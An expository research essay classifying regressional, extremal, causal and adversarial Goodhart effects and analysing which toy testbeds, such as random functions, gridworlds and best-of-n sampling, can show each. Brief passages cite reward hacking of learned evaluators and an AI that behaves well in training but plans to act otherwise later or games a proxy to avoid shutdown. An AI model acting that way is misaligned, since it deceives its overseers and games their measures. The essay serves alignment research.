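# Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart: which toy testbeds reproduce each

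## The four variants and the parts of a testbed

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a reliable guide to a goal once somebody optimises the measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who suggested in a 1975 talk on monetary targets at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". According to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he considered this a throwaway remark. Most people now know the law in a shorter form, that a measure which becomes a target is no longer a good measure. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with exams: marks normally correlate with knowledge, but a student with a strong enough incentive may cheat, which raises the mark without teaching the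 student anything. The law matters in machine learning because training pushes a system hard towards a number that only stands in for what the designers want.

The name "Goodhart's law" covers several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy. In the paper's notation, a system has possible states s, the goal G(s) is the true value of each state, and the proxy M(s) is its measured score. The regulator, the party that holds the goal, does not know G well enough to act on it and so acts on M. In the simplest case, the regulator keeps only the states where M(s) ≥ c, and optimises harder by raising the threshold c.

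In "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law", Manheim and Garrabrant separate four ways the relation between a proxy and its goal can collapse: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They concede that these categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed, since nobody had formally defined the older terms.

### Four ways for height to mislead a coach

Suppose a basketball coach wants skilled players (the goal) but can judge them only by height (the proxy). Height helps in basketball, and among ordinary players it correlates with skill.

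In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for a high error. The simple model is M = G + noise, where M is the proxy, G is the goal and the noise is normally distributed. A candidate with an exceptional M probably has a good G and probably also had lucky noise, so G tends to fall short of M. If goal and noise both average zero and vary equally, candidates who score 10 on the proxy will average 5 on the goal. Height as a proxy for basketball skill shows the same effect, although the two have different units and can only be compared by rank. One winner of the NBA's Most Valuable Player award stood 6'3" (1.91 m), and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably play decently but not nearly as well.

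The coach is still right to prefer the taller man if height is all he knows, because expected skill keeps rising with height. But he should not expect the trend to hold at full strength for the team he picked. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that a Bayesian estimate removes this predictable disappointment by pulling each prediction back towards typical values to allow for the noise, though it does not necessarily help him pick better players. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

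The term is still used, though not always in quite this sense. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), a paper on AI systems that promise to follow instructions about process and then do not, presents its first theorem as a case of regressional Goodhart, which it describes as a correlation that breaks at the optimum. In the simple model above, the goal lags behind the proxy, but nothing breaks at the optimum.

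In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches states unlike those in which people observed the relation between the proxy and the goal. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball across ordinary heights, but that trend does not extend to Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8'11" (2.72 m), who needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two subtypes of extremal Goodhart. In model insufficiency, the relation is the same everywhere, but the regulator has learned too simple a version of it, such as a straight line, because the curvature was too slight to notice in the observed range. In a change in regime, the relation itself changes beyond some boundary, so that G = M + x holds up to a proxy value a, and G = M + y holds above it. Wadlow looks like an example of the second subtype, since his height came from a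 different process, a pituitary disorder. Demski and Garrabrant find the extremal variant especially worrying because weak optimisation may give no sign of it.

Causal Goodhart comes from the regulator's own action. The coach notices that tall players do better and buys the whole team high-heeled shoes. Measured height goes up, but the players slow down and injure their feet. Height does correlate with performance, but the shoes raise measured height without giving the team whatever makes tall players good.

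The heels come close to the subtype that Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, in which the regulator changes only the metric. Writing false heights in the team programme would be the pure case. In an intermediary intervention, the regulator sets some variable on the causal chain between goal and metric. If skill earns a player minutes on court, and minutes bring points, then a coach who hands out more minutes raises points without improving skill. In a shared cause intervention, the regulator acts on something that affects both goal and metric. Good food in childhood might increase both height and strength, and an academy that fed all its children equally well would remove that source of variation, so height would then predict ability less well.

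The academy's players may well be better than before, though. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point about their own example, in which a teacher trains general test-taking skills and so weakens the correlation between two tests, but the outcome need not be worse. A proxy can lose its information while the goal improves, which matters when deciding what a testbed should measure.

Adversarial Goodhart needs a second agent with goals of its own. For example, a college player who wants an early place in the draft knows that scouts look at height. He grows his hair upwards, asks the scouts to measure him first thing in the morning before the day compresses his spine, or tells the press officer that he is seven feet tall. As in the high heels example, the proxy rises and the skill does not, but this case differs in who acted and for what purpose. Classifying such a case therefore requires identifying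 the regulator. Manheim and Garrabrant treat a teacher who alters grades as a case of causal Goodhart if the teacher is the regulator, and as adversarial if the teacher is an agent working under a regulator.

This variant has two main subtypes. In adversarial misalignment, an agent makes its own selection in advance, knowing how the regulator will select afterwards. A sports agency that knew scouts chose by height could put forward only the tall clients whose contracts paid it best, so that the scouts' picks served the agency. In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the motive by attaching an incentive to the metric. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Similarly, if a club paid its recruits by the centimetre, many would style their hair to increase their measured height.

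Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four variants tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. They offer this as a rough ordering and give no measurements for it. If the ordering is even roughly right, a test that applies only weak optimisation and finds only regressional error is poor evidence that the other three are absent.

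### Selection and intervention

Manheim and Garrabrant draw their main distinction between the first two variants and the causal one. Regressional and extremal Goodhart need only selection, in which the coach picks from existing players without changing any of them. Causal Goodhart needs an intervention, in which the coach sets the height himself. After that, height no longer carries information about its usual causes, because it no longer depends on them.

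In the notation of causal inference, selection concerns E[G | M = m], the average value of the goal among states where the proxy happens to equal m, while intervention concerns E[G | do(M = m)], the average after somebody has forced the proxy to equal m. The two can differ by any amount. If the proxy has no effect on the goal, as with the false entry in the programme, then E[G | do(M = m)] is the plain average E[G] for every m, however strong the original correlation was.

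To check whether a failure is causal, the coach can sample from people who already have a given height instead of raising his players to it. If the failure goes away, it was causal. Regressional error will remain, and so will an extremal failure if the height is extreme enough.

Causal Goodhart requires a regulator to intervene on the basis of a mistaken causal picture, not just to hold one. For example, he may believe that height directly causes skill when both depend on a third factor. As long as he only selects, this mistake worsens regressional or extremal error but does not produce causal Goodhart.

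The essay *Selection vs Control* draws a distinction between two kinds of optimiser that is easy to confuse with this one. A selection process can try any option directly and get feedback on it. Its earlier tries do not change how good the later options are, and only the final choice counts. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path, and every decision affects both the result and the decisions still open to it. The essay's distinction concerns how the optimiser searches, whereas intervention concerns how its actions affect the link between proxy and goal.

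Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent with rewards, mixes the two. Within one attempt, the agent acts on its world step by step. Over the whole of training, the algorithm compares many attempts and keeps what scored well. The essay notes that people often use reinforcement learning this way, as a means of producing a good agent. Whether a trained agent in a toy world "selects" or "intervenes" therefore depends on whether one looks at the whole of training or at a single attempt.

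### What goes into a testbed

Nobody can compute G outside the laboratory, so people use proxies and seldom notice when one fails. A testbed is a small artificial environment whose designer can compute both G and M and watch them diverge.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reduces the setup to a space of possible samples, a probability distribution over it, a true objective and a proxy objective. An optimiser uses the proxy to produce a new distribution over the same space, and the average of the true objective under that distribution measures its success. The optimiser must not have access to the true objective. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, arrange this by giving each environment a reward function, which the agent observes, and a hidden performance function, which scores what the designers want. They note that in real cases the human designer cannot access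 the performance function either.

The remaining part is a way to vary optimisation pressure. With best-of-n sampling, the optimiser draws n options at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy value, so raising n increases the pressure. This method is crude, but OpenAI recommends it for studies of Goodhart's law because it performs reliably and its mathematics is simple. It can also be effective. OpenAI's WebGPT, a language model that answers questions by browsing the web, did better with best-of-64 than with reinforcement learning.

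Karwowski and colleagues need a way to vary optimization pressure on agents that act over many steps. One of their two methods adds a bonus for randomness to the proxy reward, equal to α times the entropy of the agent's choices. They define the pressure as λ = e^(−α). Near λ = 0 the bonus outweighs the proxy reward and the agent moves almost at random, and near λ = 1 the agent pursues the proxy with hardly any restraint. An experimenter who cannot vary the pressure sees only the end point, and cannot tell whether performance on the true goal never improved or improved for a while and then fell.

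People who build testbeds define failure differently. Manheim and Garrabrant require only that the relation between goal and proxy collapse. Karwowski and colleagues look for a drop in true reward from its best value at any setting of the dial to its value at full pressure. *Constructing Goodhart* sets a stricter standard, requiring a model in which optimising something almost right gives worse results than not optimising at all. Such a model is surprisingly hard to build. In the most obvious attempt, where the optimiser sees only a random function of the true value, more optimisation still improves the true value on average in a wide range of cases. The regressional coach, for example, does better than a coach who picks blindly. A testbed can therefore meet the first standard and fail the other two, so reports of "Goodharting" are hard to compare unless they state which standard they used.

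The simplest environments are random functions. The designer creates a set of options, randomly draws a goal value and a proxy value for each, usually with some correlation between the two, and lets the optimiser pick. Picking an option doesn't affect the others or how the values were generated.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a sequence of steps in which actions can affect later states. It has a set of states and a set of actions. At each step the agent observes the current state and takes an action, a transition rule gives the probabilities of the next state, and a reward function R gives the reward. A starting distribution gives the probability of each initial state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and its expected return is the average of the sum of γ^t · R(s_t, a_t) over the steps t.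 To turn an MDP into a Goodhart testbed, the designer writes two reward functions for the same states and actions, trains the agent on one and scores it on the other. Karwowski and colleagues do this in several families of MDP, including one with randomly drawn transition probabilities.

A gridworld is an MDP laid out like a chess board. In the version used by Leike and colleagues, the board is at most ten cells by ten, and the agent moves one cell left, right, up or down unless a wall stops it. Several of their boards have a goal cell worth 50 points. The agent normally loses one point per step, and an episode ends after at most 100 steps. They chose small boards to make the learning problem easy and limit confounding factors. They also propose these gridworlds as a minimal safety check, arguing that an algorithm that misbehaves in them is unlikely to behave safely in more complicated environments.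 Doing well on such a small board, however, is only weak evidence that an agent would behave safely in those environments.

Suppose a run in one of these worlds ends with a high proxy score but a disappointing goal score. The designer knows both scores exactly, which no real regulator does, but any of the four mechanisms could have produced them. A contributor to an online forum on AI alignment asked for a clear way to characterise which Goodhart failure is occurring in a toy world with simple optimisers, and sketched a world of pushable blocks to try it on. What must such a world contain for each of the four failures to be possible?

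## What a testbed must contain to show each variant

Manheim and Garrabrant define the four variants but do not list what a testbed needs for each. The checklist below is inferred from their definitions. In the checklist, "undisturbed data" means records from a time when nobody was setting the variable in question.

| Variant | What the testbed must contain |
|---|---|
| Regressional | A proxy that differs from the goal, and an optimiser that selects on it |
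| Extremal | A fitting region, where somebody observed or learned the relation between proxy and goal, and reachable states outside it where that relation fails |
| Causal | A variable that the optimiser can set, and a proxy that looked informative in undisturbed data |
| Adversarial | A second optimiser with a goal of its own, which knows the metric and responds to it |

Almost any testbed shows regressional Goodhart. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that this makes the category too easy to satisfy. If seven-footers still play basketball better on average than shorter men, then height is no worse a measure of ability than it was before anyone selected on it, and the relationship has not collapsed. That seems right as a reading of Goodhart's original remark. For someone building a testbed, it mainly means that finding regressional error is not an achievement.

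To show extremal Goodhart, a testbed needs a region where the proxy tracks the goal and a more extreme region where that relationship changes. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's original post on the four variants, points out that extremal Goodhart does not occur when goal and proxy follow a joint normal distribution, because the same relationship holds however far out one samples. If the designer writes the proxy by hand, they also have to specify the region where it is supposed to hold. For a learned evaluator, the training data defines that region. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a language model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score stops tracking quality.

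The causal row requires a variable that a regulator sets and data from before the regulator intervenes, which are easy to leave out. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Enough windmills in one area slow the wind, and the model no longer holds there. The regulator sets the number and location of the windmills, and the undisturbed data are the wind readings from before any were built. Without those readings, there would be no established relation for the windmills to change.

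People who model Goodhart's law with causal diagrams, which draw an arrow from each cause to its effect, make a similar separation. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* uses an intervention I, a target T and a measure M, with arrows I → T → M. The agent first learns the diagram by observation alone and intervenes later. Causal Goodhart is a mistake about structure, such as acting on something that is not upstream of the target. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude that learning from causally structured data while ignoring the structure can pull the proxy away from the goal. They separate three structures, one of which is a hidden common cause. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the idea to models trained on human ratings. People's ratings correlate with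 length and a confident tone, so a reward model learns to score those features highly. A language model trained against it produces longer and more confident answers that people like no better.

To show adversarial Goodhart, a testbed needs a second agent that can find out what the regulator measures. In the adversarial model in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, this agent has its own goal W and competes with the regulator for the same resources. It gains by making high proxy values coincide with high W, which stops them from coinciding with what the regulator wants. It has to know the proxy to do this, and *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests secrecy as a possible defence against adversaries who are not superintelligent.

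The second agent also needs a weakness to exploit. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (Fronsdal, 2024) treats adversarial Goodhart as a way of exploiting the other mechanisms rather than as a mechanism itself. In a comment on *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Manheim similarly says that every multi-agent failure is a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

### Why a fixed table of options cannot show causal Goodhart

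The plain random-function testbed cannot show causal Goodhart, which requires that setting the proxy M to some value m gives a different average goal value from observing M = m. In this testbed, one optimiser picks from options whose goal and proxy values are fixed, so it can get M = m only by picking an option that already has that proxy value. Its average goal value is therefore the same as if it had drawn options at random and kept those with M = m.

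In this testbed's causal diagram, arrows run from the choice of option to the goal and to the proxy. Setting a variable by action cuts only the arrows that lead into it. When the optimiser sets the choice, it replaces whatever used to make the choice, such as a random draw, but the goal and proxy depend on the choice exactly as before. A lone optimiser choosing from a fixed table can therefore produce only regressional and extremal Goodhart, though this is an inference from Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions.

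Several formal treatments of Goodhart's law model only selection. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) represents optimisation as conditioning on M > m and letting m grow. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a goal, a measure and a discrepancy between them that is mostly independent of the goal, which is close to a mathematical version of a random-function testbed. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selection alone can still lower the expected goal under further optimisation if the discrepancy has a much heavier tail than the goal, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than extreme successes. A goal that falls as optimisation pressure rises is therefore not evidence of causal Goodhart.

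A gridworld of the standard design, which Karwowski and colleagues use, can be written as a very long table of options, even though its agent acts. The true and proxy reward functions never change, so each policy has one expected true return and one expected proxy return. Each row of the table is a policy with its two returns, and training searches the rows by proxy return.

The case also fails within a single episode. The agent's moves change its state and what it can do next, but they can't change the rules that assign the two rewards at each step. Like the argument about random functions, this is an inference from the definitions, not a result that Karwowski and colleagues state.

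### A coordinate that raises only the proxy

The obvious fix is to build the manipulation into the options. Each option gets a coordinate z that raises the proxy M but has no effect on the goal G, so that M = G + z. An optimiser that picks options for their high z raises M without improving G, like the coach who printed false heights in the programme.

Fronsdal's formal model supports this reading. In it, an agent's parameters influence both the proxy and the goal through a causal diagram. The agent has a potential means of tampering if it can influence a variable whose increase helps one and harms the other or leaves it unchanged. The coordinate z qualifies, as what Fronsdal calls an independent cause. So does Fronsdal's example of an environment whose proxy does not distinguish rocks from diamonds, which a designer could build on a grid with two fixed rewards.

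*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a case small enough to check by hand. A language model can give three answers to a prompt:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the unoptimised model gives it | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| True acceptability | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Spurious score | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Reward (0.6 × acceptability + 0.4 × spurious score) | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

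Reward and acceptability correlate at about 0.88 across the unoptimised model's answers, but an optimiser that maximises the reward picks the third answer, the worst of the three. The unoptimised model does better, with an average acceptability of 0.743. This looks like a clear case of gaming the metric.

But this failure is not causal by the coach's check. When the unoptimised model happens to give an answer with a reward of 0.64, it is the third answer, which has an acceptability of 0.4. The optimiser got the same acceptability by choosing that answer, so the failure remains without optimisation.

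Manheim and Garrabrant call something like z an ignored additional cause, where the metric depends on the goal and also on some X that the regulator overlooked. If the regulator only selects, they class the result as worsened regressional Goodhart when X behaves like the error the regulator had assumed, and as extremal Goodhart when X has a different distribution or acts nonlinearly. The same extra cause appears in their account of the cobra effect, but there it was constant or unobserved in the structure the regulator first considered, and an agent then changes it. They count the cobra effect as a form of causal Goodhart.

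The causal-diagram models classify z differently. It is tampering under Fronsdal's rule, but it would be regressional under Mateusz's typology, which treats regressional noise as a direct arrow from the intervention to the measure, bypassing the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) likewise treats causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart that would look much the same in its experiments. A high proxy value and a poor goal value are not enough to determine which classification applies to a run.

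A testbed can isolate causal Goodhart by comparing the optimiser's results with undisturbed data. Suppose, for illustration, that the proxy is M = G + z, where the goal G and the other component z are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Among undisturbed draws with M = 2, the average goal is 1. About 8% of draws exceed 2, so this proxy value is not extreme. Now let the optimiser set z directly while G is still drawn at random. If it adjusts z until M = 2, the average goal is 0, because changing z does not affect G. An optimiser that could only choose among undisturbed draws with M = 2 would get an average goal of 1. The proxy formula is the same in both cases, and the difference of 1 is the causal part of the loss. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) builds a sequential problem of this kind, in which a dog can press a button that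 sets its barometer to "high".

A causal diagram of the environment is not enough on its own either. *Constructing Goodhart* recommends such diagrams over generic random functions, and uses the story of Soviet nail factories that had to meet targets for the number of nails. The value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Extra machines affect value only through number, so number is a good proxy for deciding how many machines to install. A smaller mould raises the number but shrinks the nails, so number is a misleading proxy for choosing the mould. Even so, a diagram with random parameters will probably not show the effect at first, because a change that raises the number is as likely to improve the other qualities as to harm them. The trade-off becomes unavoidable once the factory has made every improvement that doesn't worsen another quality.

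Whether the nail factory shows causal Goodhart depends on how the planners came to trust the count. If they looked at factories with different moulds and chose those with the highest counts, they were only selecting. The failure is causal if they learned to trust the count in years when only the number of machines varied, then ordered smaller moulds to raise it. In that case, their own action broke the relation they had relied on. The count should stay within the range of the earlier years to keep extremal failure out of the comparison.

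### Whether a trained policy is the other agent

The factory manager who shrinks the mould to earn a bonus is a second agent. A random function with one optimiser has no second agent, because the options in a table have no aims and do not react to being measured.

The checklist requires an agent that responds to the metric, and a fixed table can at most record the result of a past response. A designer could add a column W for a rival's goal and draw the values so that high M goes with high W and low G. The optimiser would then serve the rival, but the table would be the same whether a rival or a random draw had produced it. If the designer switched to another proxy, the entries would stay where they are, whereas a real rival would rearrange them.

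The standard gridworld is harder to classify because it does contain a learning agent, and the classification depends on how we view that agent. If the policy is the designer's tool, the designer is the only agent, holding the goal and acting on the proxy through training. If the designer is instead a regulator who rewards the policy as a separate agent, then Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for a cobra effect, in which the agent's new goal is its earlier goal plus the regulator's metric, fits fairly well. The same choice arises in their example of a teacher who alters grades.

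The second reading makes the adversarial category too broad to be useful for classifying testbeds. A policy that starts from random weights has no meaningful earlier goal, so the formula leaves only the metric as its goal. Because the metric differs slightly from what the regulator wants, the policy counts as having "different goals", and every failure of a reward-trained agent becomes adversarial, including an ordinary regressional shortfall.

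Exploiting a flaw in the proxy also does not show that a policy has aims of its own. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), an optimiser can concentrate on an evaluator's weakness without representing it, just by keeping the outputs that score well. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the wider literature, that the gap between proxy and quality is a property of the proxy, not of the optimiser's intent.

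Some trained agents clearly should count, though. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of an AI that does what people want during training, while it is too weak to take over, but intends to do something else later. Fronsdal formally states a similar requirement, that the agent has a goal whose pursuit lowers the true goal and some reason to keep the proxy high, such as avoiding shutdown. Fronsdal leaves open whether anyone can clearly distinguish this from the honest pursuit of a bad proxy.

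The problem is easier in a testbed because the designer can decide what the second agent wants. A workable rule is that the agent should have a goal that the designer can write down separately from the proxy and that stays the same when the proxy changes. This rule goes beyond what either Fronsdal or Manheim and Garrabrant propose. For example, a college player who wants to be drafted still wants it when the scouts switch from height to sprint times, so he stops growing out his hair for extra height and buys lighter shoes. By this rule, a standard gridworld does not show adversarial Goodhart, because a fresh policy trained on a new proxy reward has no goal that persists from before the change. Someone who treats the policy as a paid agent could still say that it does, but should then specify who the regulator is.

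Random functions and gridworlds can still show causal and adversarial Goodhart in some designs. A random function can show causal Goodhart if the optimiser can set one input directly and the designer has data recorded before anyone did so. It can show adversarial Goodhart if one optimiser first removes some options to serve its own goal, knowing that another will then choose among the rest by the proxy. A gridworld can include a gauge that the agent can reach, or a second agent. Neither testbed can show these variants if it has a single optimiser, fixed values for goal and proxy, and no data from before the optimiser intervened, unless the optimiser itself counts as the regulator's opponent.

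## Random functions and regressional Goodhart

The plain random-function testbed takes only a few lines of code. It draws a random goal value for each of n options and adds independent noise to each to get the proxy. It then picks the option with the highest proxy, records its goal value, and averages this value over many fresh draws. Repeating the process with a larger n raises the optimisation pressure.

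Suppose goal and noise are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The averages are then:

| Options searched | Highest proxy | Goal of the chosen option | Highest goal available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

With 1,000 options, the option with the highest proxy score has an expected proxy score of 4.58 but an expected goal value of 2.29. Selecting directly on the goal would give 3.24. A testbed should report both the missed opportunity from noise (3.24 − 2.29 = 0.95) and the disappointment (4.58 − 2.29 = 2.29).

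The chosen option's goal is half its proxy in every row. To see why, write the goal as G = kM + R, and choose k so that the remainder R is uncorrelated with the proxy M. This requires k = Cov(G, M)/Var(M). Because the noise is independent of the goal, Cov(G, M) is just Var(G), and Var(M) is Var(G) + Var(noise). Uncorrelated variables that are jointly normal are also independent, so R averages zero at every value of M. Therefore

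E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)).

The fraction is the shrinkage factor, which is 1/2 here and would be 1/4 if the noise had variance 3. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove a version for non-zero means, and show that it holds approximately when the goal is normally distributed and the noise has any distribution confined to a narrow range.

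Because the factor is always positive and searching more options always raises the highest proxy, the expected goal keeps rising. In the table, the optimiser gets about 71% of the highest available goal however many options it searches. The gap between proxy and goal widens with more search, but the expected goal never falls, so the testbed produces no Goodhart curve.

Single runs can suggest otherwise, because the chosen option's goal value varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.75. If one run searches 1,000 options and another searches 10,000, the second will end with the lower goal value about a third of the time. Someone who plots one run per setting may therefore mistake noise for a Goodhart curve.

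### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is the practical form of this testbed. The options are a language model's n answers to a prompt, their real quality is the goal, and a reward model's score is the proxy. The main difference is that the error comes from how the reward model scores each answer instead of being drawn separately, so it may well depend on the answer's quality.

OpenAI describes a way to estimate an entire best-of-n curve from one set of N samples, which takes less computation than rerunning the search many times at each n. N must be at least as large as the biggest n of interest. The method ranks the samples by proxy from worst to best. The sample with rank i has the highest proxy score in C(i−1, n−1) of the possible subsets of size n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying each sample's goal value by that number, adding the results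 and dividing by C(N, n) gives an estimate of the average goal value under best-of-n. When n is close to N, the estimate depends on only a few of the samples.

To compare best-of-n with other methods, researchers often measure optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution P and an original distribution Q,

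KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n−1)/n when no two options tie on the proxy, and this formula is an upper bound if ties are possible. Searching over 1,000 options gives about 5.9 nats. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 options, which is why OpenAI considers the method suitable only for a small amount of optimisation.

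However, KL is a poor measure for comparing methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without adding optimisation.

Best-of-n can only return outputs that the original model could have written. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that whether best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces it and on the number of draws.

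### Noise with rare, large errors

We can model a rare exploit by keeping the goals normally distributed but replacing the normal noise with a glitch. The glitch adds 20 to the proxy of one option in a thousand, at random, and leaves every other proxy exact.

| Options searched | Average goal of the chosen option |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.37 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 |
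| 100,000 | 2.51 |

Among 100 options, the chance that at least one is glitched is only about 10%, so the optimiser nearly always picks the truly best option. Among 1,000, the chance is 63%, and if there is a glitched option, the optimiser picks it however low its goal value is. By 100,000, there are about a hundred glitched options, all with the same bonus. The optimiser picks the best of these, so the goal value of its choice recovers.

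This proxy correlates with the goal at 0.85, compared with 0.71 for the one with normal noise, but it still does much worse at 1,000 options. Overall correlation is therefore a poor guide to how well a proxy will perform under selection.

The recovery depends on the error having a largest possible value, and heavy-tailed noise has no such limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. In a power law, for example, that chance falls like 1/x³ or some other power of 1/x.

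The effect of selecting for a high proxy depends on how much a higher goal value helps an option reach one. With standard normal noise, an option with a goal value of 1 is about 110 times as likely to reach a proxy value of 5 as an option with a goal value of 0, and this advantage grows as the threshold rises. With noise whose tail is 1/x³, the better option is only about twice as likely to reach 5, and only 6% more likely to reach 50. Under this noise, almost every option that reaches 50 does so because of a huge error, which is nearly as likely to occur for a poor option as for a good one.

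With exponential noise, which is the boundary between the two, the advantage is the same at every high threshold, so the goal settles at a fixed level.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens on either side of this boundary. They keep only options with M ≥ t and let t grow. If goal and noise are independent, the average goal returns to what it was with no selection at all, provided that:

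- the goal has a finite average;
- the noise is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, which means that for large x the sum of two independent draws exceeds x about twice as often as one draw does;
- the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, so that t^p × P(G > t)/P(noise > t) goes to zero for some p > 1.

In the opposite case, P(noise > t + 1)/P(noise > t) goes to zero, as it does for normal noise. If the goal has a finite average and no upper limit, the average goal among the selected options then grows without limit.

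"Catastrophic" is a strong word for a result that only returns to the starting point. Independent noise can't make selection worse on average than a random pick, because a higher goal value always makes an option at least as likely to pass the threshold. The heavy-tailed testbed therefore can't meet the standard in *Constructing Goodhart*, which requires a result worse than no optimisation, though it meets the weaker standard of Karwowski and colleagues by producing a Goodhart curve.

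El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* works through specific pairs of distributions. It keeps the top fraction α of options, ranked by the proxy, and studies what happens as α shrinks.

| Goal | Independent error | As selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal rises, then levels off |
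| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to its unselected average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The proxy becomes an excellent guide to the goal |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Goal and proxy become negatively correlated |

More search stops helping when the goal is bounded and the error's tail is as heavy as an exponential. It does harm when the error's tail is heavier than both an exponential and the goal's tail. A heavy-tailed error is harmless if the goal's tail is even heavier, since the most extreme options are then extreme because they are good.

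The correlation is negative because an option with a lower goal value needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and a power-law error that exceeds a higher minimum tends to exceed it by more. So among the options that pass, the highest proxy values tend to go with the lowest goal values.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with heavy-tailed errors, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. At ρ = 0.99 that rules out taking fewer than the top 14%, and safely taking the top 1% would need ρ = 0.99995. This warning is specific to heavy tails. In the normal testbed, picking one option in 10,000 still helps even though ρ is only 0.71.

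A testbed can also be too small to show the effect. In one of their examples, where goal and error both follow power laws, the harm begins only when selection reaches about one option in four million, so an experimenter who stopped at 100,000 options would have judged the proxy safe.

A curve that has turned once can turn again. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a theorem that, under general conditions, the true reward in best-of-n has at most one turning point. The glitch testbed has two turning points, so the theorem can't cover every random function. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also found a rise, a fall and a second rise numerically with log-normal errors, but they couldn't prove this pattern and warn that the computation may be unreliable.

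Some newer selection methods try to estimate the shape of the reward's upper tail before deciding how hard to optimise. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes one, Best-of-Tails, which uses this estimate to choose between a bolder and a more cautious selection rule. But a heavy tail in the proxy may come from the error or from the goal. These cases call for opposite responses, and the proxy scores alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

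### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers often use KL divergence to limit how far a model moves from the original during training, as well as to measure how far it has moved. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and training then adjusts the language model to raise its predicted rating. Developers subtract a penalty from that rating, β × KL, which grows as the trained model moves away from the original. They hope the reward model stays accurate near the original.

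Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, then for any average reward and any limit above zero on KL divergence from that model, some policy reaches that average within the limit. The policy behaves almost exactly like the original model but produces answers with enormous rewards slightly more often.

If a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, its chance of exceeding 1,000 is one in a billion. Raising that chance to 1%, while keeping relative probabilities above and below 1,000 unchanged, increases the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Raising the chance of exceeding a million to 1 in 100,000 instead also increases the average by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. For a standard normal reward, raising the average by 15 requires a KL divergence of at least 112.5 nats.

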